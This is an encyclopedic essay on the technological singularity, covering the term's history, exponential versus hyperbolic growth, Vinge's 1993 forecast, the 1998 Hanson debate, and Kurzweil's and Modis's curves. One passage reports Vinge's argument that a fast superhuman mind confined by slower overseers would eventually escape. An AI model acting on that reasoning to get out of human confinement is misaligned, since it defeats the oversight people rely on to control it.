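# The technological singularity: the intelligence explosion argument and whether a superintelligence would concentrate on a single subject

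## What a technological singularity is said to be

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most versions of the forecast, the change begins once machines become better than people at designing machines. A few writers have also guessed at what such a mind would do, and some of their guesses amount to saying that it would devote itself to a single subject. Both "singularity" and "a single subject" have had several meanings since the 1950s, so the terms need defining first.

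### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it is undefined, and its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, his obituary of a colleague who had created much of game theory and worked on early electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology and ways of life changing ever faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before.

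Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He also wrote his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, as he explained in a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam, 1957). Nothing in the passage concerns machines that outthink people.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that connection. He later told the magazine *Locus* that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and he put the idea into print in *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces both passages, and Vinge's own web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the *Omni* piece as his first use of the idea in print. He compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, from which not even light escapes. Physicists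 call the edge of that region the event horizon and the point at its centre the singularity. Stephen Hawking, in a remark quoted by the Long Now Foundation, said that the laws of science and the power to predict both fail at the singularity. The word therefore suggested both a quantity that becomes infinite and a point beyond which nobody can predict.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress that becomes too advanced to follow. Vinge (1993) instead called superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that set out his forecast. Later accounts often credit him with the term, among them Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on the subject. That looks right for the full phrase "technological singularity", though the word "singularity" alone was in use a quarter of a century earlier.

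The word soon took on meanings other than Vinge's. In the dictionary's 1989 example, from a story in *Analog*, it means a time when technology changes so quickly that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up, with no mention of superhuman minds. In a 2011 example from *The New Yorker*, it means the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, AI safety researchers now seldom use the word and prefer narrower terms. Company heads have been more willing to use it. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", about a change he believed was already under way.

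### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the main uses of the term "singularity" into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest claim, which he called the core claim, and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so each century brings more technological change than the last. On this view, people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the past fifty expect too little change. The strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

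The "event horizon" view in Yudkowsky's list treats the singularity as a limit to prediction. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and on this view better minds would produce a future different in kind. The strong form of the view is that nobody can say anything about that future, just as nobody can tell where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as it does. The example does not fully support this claim, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still forecast who will win.

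The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The idea is that intelligence makes technology, and if technology can make greater intelligence, each can improve the other in a loop. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability rises far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

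Any of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose that inventions keep coming faster, but people make all of them and no machine ever matches its designers. Change then accelerates, but people can still forecast it and there is no intelligence explosion. Sandberg describes a simple model, which he traces to Yudkowsky, in which only the limit to prediction holds. Machine ability rises by the same amount every year while human ability stays constant. Once machines surpass people, people live beside minds they cannot predict, even though change has not sped up and no machine has improved another. An intelligence explosion could follow a century of stagnation if one laboratory happened to build a machine able to design its own successor. If the makers knew the machine's goals, they could foresee much of what came next.

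Yudkowsky stressed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who predicts the state of the world in 2099 from today's trend in chip improvement assumes that people can predict what superhuman minds will do and that those minds will not change the trend.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument depends on the difference between two kinds of curve. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially. It is 1,024 times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, and it remains finite at every later date.

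If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These times never add up to more than two years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Time needed, one doubling a year | Time needed, each doubling half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
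| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 2 years less 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 years | 2 years less 1 minute |

The sizes in the last column lie on the curve 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years. This curve is a hyperbola, so the growth is called hyperbolic, and it has the same kind of singularity at t = 2 that 1/x has at x = 0. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a toy model of this type that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, built in 1985. If AI systems do the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they work and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

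The two curves differ in how strongly a quantity's size feeds back into its growth. When the quantity doubles, its speed of growth doubles under exponential growth and quadruples on the hyperbola above. Economists often write both as one formula, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the size raised to some power p. Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and slower if p is below 1. If p is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

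A quantity that keeps doubling becomes infinite in a finite time only if its doubling times shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. If the doublings took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the quantity would outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

One famous example of hyperbolic growth comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. It extended the growth of the human population over the past two thousand years and found that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe this would happen, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, but the fit was serious. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth at first and hyperbolic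 growth only from about 1700, with the infinite point in 2030.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. If living standards stay at subsistence, population then grows in proportion to its square, which is the fourfold rule again. People kept inventing, but population departed from the curve long before its end date. Sandberg places the departure in the 1970s, and *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributes it mostly to falling fertility.

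### Why a real process leaves the curve

Hyperbolic growth would require infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, but each round takes time. In the table above, the twenty-first doubling would have to happen in thirty seconds and the thirty-first in three hundredths of a second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives rough durations for real rounds. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery takes decades. The faster rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so they probably stop producing gains while the slower ones continue.

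Suppose that each round doubles ability, and that the rounds can shrink to one week but no further. Once they reach that limit, growth is exponential. Ability then doubles fifty-two times a year but never becomes infinite.

Chips, training data and known methods may also each run out of room for improvement. Even a civilisation that spreads through space can go no faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time. Sandberg notes that any growth that depends on resources must eventually slow to roughly that rate. Exponential growth therefore can't continue indefinitely either. Growth that looked exponential or hyperbolic turns out to have been the lower part of an S-shaped curve that flattens near some maximum.

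One exception is the average time a system works between mistakes of a given kind. If the system stops making those mistakes, the average becomes infinite. This is possible because it only requires a success rate of 100 per cent. An infinite value on a narrow measure like this does not make the system intelligent in general.

Few people, if any, expect infinite progress, and Sandberg complains of critics who dismiss the whole subject as though its defenders did. A process that follows the hyperbola for twenty doublings and then stops following it still multiplies the growing quantity by about a million. The main disagreement is about whether such a process would start and how far it would get before it left the curve.

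### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Deep Blue does not meet this definition, because it beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of work. Current usage covers more than a single machine rewriting its own program, which is what the name suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also applies the term to an AI system that designs a separate successor, to a laboratory where people still do nearly everything with some help from AI, and to gains that soon peter out.

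An intelligence explosion is a series of machine generations, each designing a more intelligent successor, that ends far above human ability. This is only one way the process could go, because the outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps produce the next. If a gain of ten points leads to a gain of eight, then 6.4, and so on, the total approaches fifty points and goes no higher. If a gain of ten leads to a gain of twelve, then 14.4, and so on, the gains keep growing until some outside limit stops them.

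How suddenly superintelligence arrives is a separate question from whether AI improves itself. AISafety.info uses "hard takeoff" for a quick, abrupt transition to superintelligence, which could in principle happen without any self-improvement. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects it to begin gradually.

### Devotion to one subject

The single-subject claim is that a superintelligence would devote itself to one subject. Writers argue for it in different ways, and an example subject, such as number theory, helps to distinguish their arguments.

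Some accounts of the singularity describe a mind with a single final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. A machine whose only final goal was to prove theorems about numbers would still have reason to study metallurgy and electricity markets, because it would need computers, which require metal and power. Its knowledge may therefore be vast even though its aim is narrow. These accounts rely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

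A mind might instead choose a single interest. It could be able to think about anything but settle on number theory, for example, because it finds nothing else as worthwhile or because nothing else still puzzles it. Nobody would have assigned the subject, and the mind could drop it at any time.

A system can also be narrow in skill. One designed for number theory might outdo every mathematician but be unable to plan a journey, and by the definition above it would not be a superintelligence. Vinge hinted at something similar in 1993, when he imagined humanlike machines with "a onesidedness, a dedication" that his own era would have treated as an illness. But he was describing helpers of roughly human ability, not the greater minds that would employ them.

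Evidence for one of these versions gives little support to the others. For instance, good sales of single-purpose systems would not show what a mind would find interesting if it were free to choose.

The single-subject claim also has a far smaller literature than the explosion argument. Two journal issues, the first introduced by Awret, gathered more than twenty commissioned replies to a single article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers, and economists and computer scientists have modelled the growth of machine ability with equations. No author seems to have developed the single-subject claim into a full forecast. It appears as an example in an argument about goals, as a science journalist's guess and as a device in a novel. It is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the limit to prediction, because if people can know nothing about how a greater mind would behave,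 they have no grounds for saying whether it would care about one thing or many.

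## Vinge's forecast of 1993

Vernor Vinge thought nobody could predict what would follow the singularity, but he was willing to estimate when it would come. In his 1983 *Omni* piece, he said only that it would come "soon" and dwelt on the problem it posed for novelists. In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs an intervening nuclear war for its world to be intelligible.

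Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned the idea into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented that March at a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicts that the human era will end shortly after. Counting from the symposium, the thirty years ended in March 2023.

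In the body of the essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave this range because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims of this kind for thirty years, and he did not want a deadline that kept moving. The range differs slightly from the forecast in the abstract, which concerns having the means to create superhuman intelligence rather than creating it. Because "surprised" does not specify a probability, a reader cannot tell whether Vinge thought the chance of a date outside the range was a fifth or a fiftieth.

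### Four routes and one trend

Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

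Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification". He expected it to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but amplifying individuals would create what he called "a rather sinister elite". People also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

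All the routes except biology depend on better computers, and in notes from 2003 Vinge added that biology does too, indirectly. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he based his date largely on that trend. The forecast's weak point was uncertainty about how much further hardware had to improve. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion.

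If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, it becomes a thousand times more powerful in fifteen years and ten billion times more powerful in fifty. Computers would then match the brain in 2007 on the optimistic estimate and in 2042 on the pessimistic one, which is well outside Vinge's range. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so the hardware would probably have to become substantially more powerful than a brain before a machine became self-aware.

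Vinge based his account of what would happen afterwards on a comparison with the rise of human life. Animals mostly adapt to new problems through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would leave people as far behind as people left the other animals, and would set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Vinge expected this change to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. The comparison is better evidence for the size of the change than for its speed, because the rise of humankind is a single case and took many thousands of years.

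### Faster minds and stronger minds

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that simply runs faster. He argued that even such a mind would be hard to control, in reply to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have eleven and a half days to think for every second that passed for the masters, and over years of such time would surely find a way out. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at that speed three weeks would feel like more than fifty thousand years.

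"Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. A dog's mind, however fast it ran, would not reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and Vinge thought the gap between people and a strongly superhuman mind might be similar. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the difference would be. His main suggestion was that minds able to communicate much faster than people do through speech and writing could copy and merge parts of themselves, and could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

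In a 1996 essay that he later attached to his replies to critics, Vinge imagined large minds that form to work on one extremely complex problem and then break up into smaller minds for other tasks. This is the closest his account of strong superhumanity comes to the single-subject claim, but it gives the claim little support because the large minds concentrate on a problem only until it is finished.

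### Signs to watch for, and why the race would not stop

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press until computers matched the brain. Meanwhile, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and leave the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. When he began writing, a new idea might take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that this impression might only mean that he was losing his imagination with age.

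He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but none that would ever "wake up".

In 1998 Vinge added that the way programmers built large systems would be a powerful clue to whether the singularity was coming. If they kept using conventional engineering, with every step determined in advance, he would bet against it. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, it was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

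Vinge did not think anyone could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned such an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

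This argument assumes that rivals cannot check on one another. If they could, each might hold back without falling behind, as states have done with some weapons. Vinge did not consider agreements of this kind. He said only that people could still choose the starting conditions, and he warned that, as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which push was right.

### Can anyone predict past the event?

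Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He took the strong form of the "event horizon" view in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, where he said that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable".

To test this, the economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the debate then ran for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

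Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly and already have several sciences of the mind, he argued, they should be able to grasp the general nature of a greater mind even if the details escape them. Nick Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would still explain part of their behaviour, and that since people would build the first one, its makers' values would help predict what it did.

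In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney extended the argument with the common comparison between people and insects. Insects do not understand human society, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works quite well for dealing with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches live off humans very successfully. Similarly, people might correctly predict simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be knowledge of this kind.

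Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He retreated to a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which Hanson found hard to object to. Vinge even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on an enormous unconscious organisation and so have extraordinarily good intuition. He also wrote that if the transition was slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

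Vinge kept the word "singularity", although some list members preferred "horizon" because people who grew more intelligent would keep seeing further ahead. He answered that the change would probably be as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and that "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same person throughout. Few would describe an embryo's growth into a child as the embryo moving along to better things.

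Hanson had the stronger argument. Vinge's strong claim would rule out his own remarks about what superhuman minds would do, and his mild claim leaves room for the predictions that Bostrom and Finney had in mind. But those predictions are limited. A cockroach's instincts work on people because people tread on things, but they contain nothing about whether a particular person studies medieval law. Likewise, selection and economics might show that a superintelligence would seek energy and protect itself without showing which subjects, if any, it would find absorbing. The single-subject claim needs a further argument, such as Bostrom's appeal to the makers' values.

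Vinge had linked faster progress to faster processing, and Hanson raised two objections. Progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and the great increase in computer speeds during the twentieth century did not make progress much faster. Finney replied that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson estimated that if they supplied most of it and kept improving at the current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he doubted that even this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

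Vinge did not engage with these figures. Hanson eventually admitted that he had failed to focus the debate. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing. In a later essay, Hanson forecast a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but said that some weirdness was unavoidable in the later part.

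### If the singularity never comes

By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest argument against his forecast was that engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still fail to organise it into a mind. His half-serious law for such a world was that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a tenfold increase in power adds one unit of usefulness, a millionfold increase adds just six. In the 1998 debate he had already ranked this failure as the second most likely outcome, behind a very abrupt takeoff among finely distributed computer systems. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) considered a similar future, in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium, alongside the singularity.

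In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how the singularity might fail to arrive. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers then lose interest in more advanced chips, which nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down although they have reached no physical limit. Basic research stagnates too. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering round their care homes asking where the singularity was.

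He sketched three futures that might follow. In the first, the nuclear powers return to a Cold War standoff, and a war between them could end civilisation in an afternoon. In the second, a golden age, population falls gently, living standards rise everywhere, and people have thousands of years to absorb what they already know. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. Vinge found these cycles much more plausible than the golden age, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

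Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and its consequences "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He was again asserting the strong version of the prediction limit, but he made predictions anyway. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, he expected AIs to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. When asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them, he said "about four hours".

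### The forecast in October 2026

Vinge died in March 2024, with more than six years of his range still to run. His claims have fared unevenly.

| What Vinge expected | Position in October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The means to create superhuman intelligence by March 2023 | No machine exceeded people in nearly every field at that date | Missed, on a plain reading |
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | None appeared | Correct |
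| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | About four years remain | Open |
| Continued growth in computing power | Growth continued, mostly through many processors working in parallel | Correct |
| Intelligence amplification easier than AI | AI has advanced much faster | Looks wrong |
| Automation of higher-level work | AI systems write programs and draft professional documents | Correct |
| True technological unemployment | No lasting mass unemployment has appeared | Not so far |
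| Biological methods in the largest systems, as a sign of the singularity | Neural networks are the leading method in AI | The sign appeared |
| No way to prevent the event | Rivals keep building, and no government has tried a general ban | Untested |
| No way to predict past the event | The event has not happened | Cannot be judged |

In March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that did well in many professional examinations. GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, but Vinge had forecast that the means to create one would exist within thirty years. If somebody soon builds a superintelligence with larger versions of the same methods, his defenders could say that the means existed in time.

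Vinge's best prediction was the sign he added in 1998, for which he gave a window of ten to fifteen years. Neural networks learn from examples, their design is loosely based on brain cells, and their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. In 2012, within that window, one of them won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By Vinge's test, this made the singularity likely. However, the test was only his intuition, and a successful way of building AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

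He was also right that computing power would keep growing. He had worried that the difficulty of designing chips would slow this growth, but when the speed of individual processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, the main cause was heat, and engineers got round it by using more processors at once.

Intelligence amplification has fallen well behind. Phones gave people the network access away from their desks that Vinge had asked for, but made no one superhuman. He hoped chess tournaments would admit teams of a person and a program, but programs are now so strong that the person adds little. The Internet, which he picked as the fastest-moving project on his list, has mattered most as a store of text for training language models, a use he did not describe. No network has become superhumanly intelligent, and biologists have not produced a superhuman intellect.

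Unemployment is harder to judge than it appears in the table. Vinge meant lasting job losses rather than jobs moving to new industries, and it can take years to tell the two apart.

We may not know at the end of 2030 whether the main forecast was right either. In his notes of 2003, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or more than a century. Few people would dispute the date of a hard takeoff, but a soft one could be under way at the end of 2030 without agreement that it had begun. Some will point out that AI systems already do part of the work of developing their successors, under human direction. Vinge had allowed for this confusion in 1998, when he listed possible outcomes and put a singularity that nobody can recognise in the same entry as no singularity at all.

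## Kurzweil's curves and the date 2045

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware and gave a twenty-five-year range. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, charted the same improvement, attributed it to a general law of progress and used the curves to predict specific years.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution speeds up, whether it produces species or tools, because each stage supplies better methods for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, for example, and success attracts money for further work. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every ten years. By that estimate, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

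There is no agreed unit for overall progress, so Kurzweil's case rests mainly on computing, where he had numbers. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. He used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, but his points curved upwards. The speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth, because the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

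The 49 machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually stalls. He argued that engineers then turn to another approach, and that the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

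*The Singularity Is Near*, his book of 2005, has an appendix called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, which puts the feedback into two equations. V is the power of computers and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Together the equations give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the result is double exponential growth, which is still finite at every date. The second equation contains the strong assumption that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as at the start.

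### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) used a lower estimate of 10¹⁶ and moved the date to around 2020.

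Kurzweil thought a mind would require more than hardware. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out its methods, which would give them an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of Kurzweil, quotes a more demanding version of the 2029 forecast, in which an AI will do "everything that any human being can do" rather than only pass a conversation test.

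Kurzweil expected that by 2045, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that rate, a single year's spending would add 10³⁵ calculations per second. He put a human brain at 10¹⁶, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶, and the new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains together. He considered this change profound enough to call the singularity. The curve has no distinctive feature at 2045, so the date depends on the size of the advantage he chose. At his own growth rates, choosing a millionfold advantage would have moved the date about seven or eight years earlier, and a trillionfold advantage would have moved it about as much later.

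His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the dates 2029 and 2045 and the prediction that people will merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers. The main change is the route to human-level AI. In 2005 he relied heavily on reverse-engineering the brain, whereas in the later book he gives much of the credit to large neural networks that learn from data.

### A trend that needs no self-improving machine

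Unlike an intelligence explosion, Kurzweil's law could hold with people doing all the designing, as they did for the 49 machines on his chart. If the law holds, computing will become cheap enough for human-level AI on Kurzweil's schedule.

Kurzweil describes self-improving minds as a result of the trend he forecasts, and he did not use them to derive its dates. In the 2001 essay he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would first find ways to become more intelligent still. He also argued that a machine at the human level would necessarily go far beyond it, because machines can copy skills to one another, think faster and remember perfectly.

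Kurzweil expected the civilisation after the singularity to consist of people merged with machines and to have as many interests as the present one. He gave no reason to think that it would settle on a single subject.

### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph just tall enough for the final value seems to take off in about the seventh year. On a twenty-year graph, the first ten years lie flat along the bottom and the take-off seems to come in about the seventeenth. This is because 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t, so waiting s years has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. The blogger amitp (2005), in *singularity is near*, noted that the knee always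 appears near the right-hand edge, so people at any date will think it has just happened.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but said that its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million followed the same curve but changed the world. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the knee of the curve a claim about society, which the shape of the graph cannot support.

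Kurzweil's own parable shows the difficulty. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The last week or two really is special because the lake has an edge, but that edge also stops the growth.

### Modis on ceilings and milestones

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2012) argued that every natural growth process has a limit. He models growth with the logistic curve, in which the speed of growth depends on both how much has already occurred and how much is still possible. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent too high and the difference is plain. Modis reasoned that a process big enough to transform society must already have reached about a tenth of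 its ceiling. His examples, which included American oil production and world population, put the ceiling at 7 to 14 times the level of the supposed knee, which is far too little for a singularity.

Kurzweil answered that when one technology stalls, a new one replaces it, and that computing will not reach its final limits until after the singularity. Modis replied that a series of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

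Modis is right that growth must end, but his estimates of where it would level off were too low. He thought Internet use in the United States had stopped growing at 72 per cent of the population, and it later passed 90 per cent. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before it stopped. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had about 3 billion, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, though it is a different kind of processor. The early part of an S-curve contains little information about its final height, which is a problem for both Modis and Kurzweil.

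The two also disagreed about milestones. Kurzweil had charted major events in the history of life and technology on logarithmic scales, plotting how long ago each event occurred against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), it put the singularity in the immediate future rather than forty years away. Kurzweil replied that the line on such a graph cannot be extended, and that the graph shows only that change has accelerated. Kevin Kelly explained in his online book, The Technium, that on a graph of this type the take-off always seems to come "just about now."

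The choice of events matters as well. Because people remember recent events in more detail, a historian might list ten events from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, ten from the next 900 years and ten from the 90 after that. The gaps between events would then shrink in the same way whatever the true pace of change.

Modis calculated that exponential change implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and he thought such milestones were already overdue in 2012. The year 2025 has now passed, and few people would claim that it brought more milestones than the twentieth century, which produced antibiotics, spaceflight and the computer. But this counts against a steeper curve than Kurzweil's. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, 2025 should have brought nearly six years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000, compared with his figure of about twenty years'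 worth for the twentieth century.

### The price of computing since 2001

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is easier to check. The formula in his 2001 essay gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999 and advertised about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is a thirtieth of the forecast per dollar. The advertised figure counts very crude 4-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card reaches roughly a thousandth of the forecast per dollar. Kurzweil's dollars are adjusted for inflation, which would about halve either gap, but including the price of a computer to run the card would widen it again.

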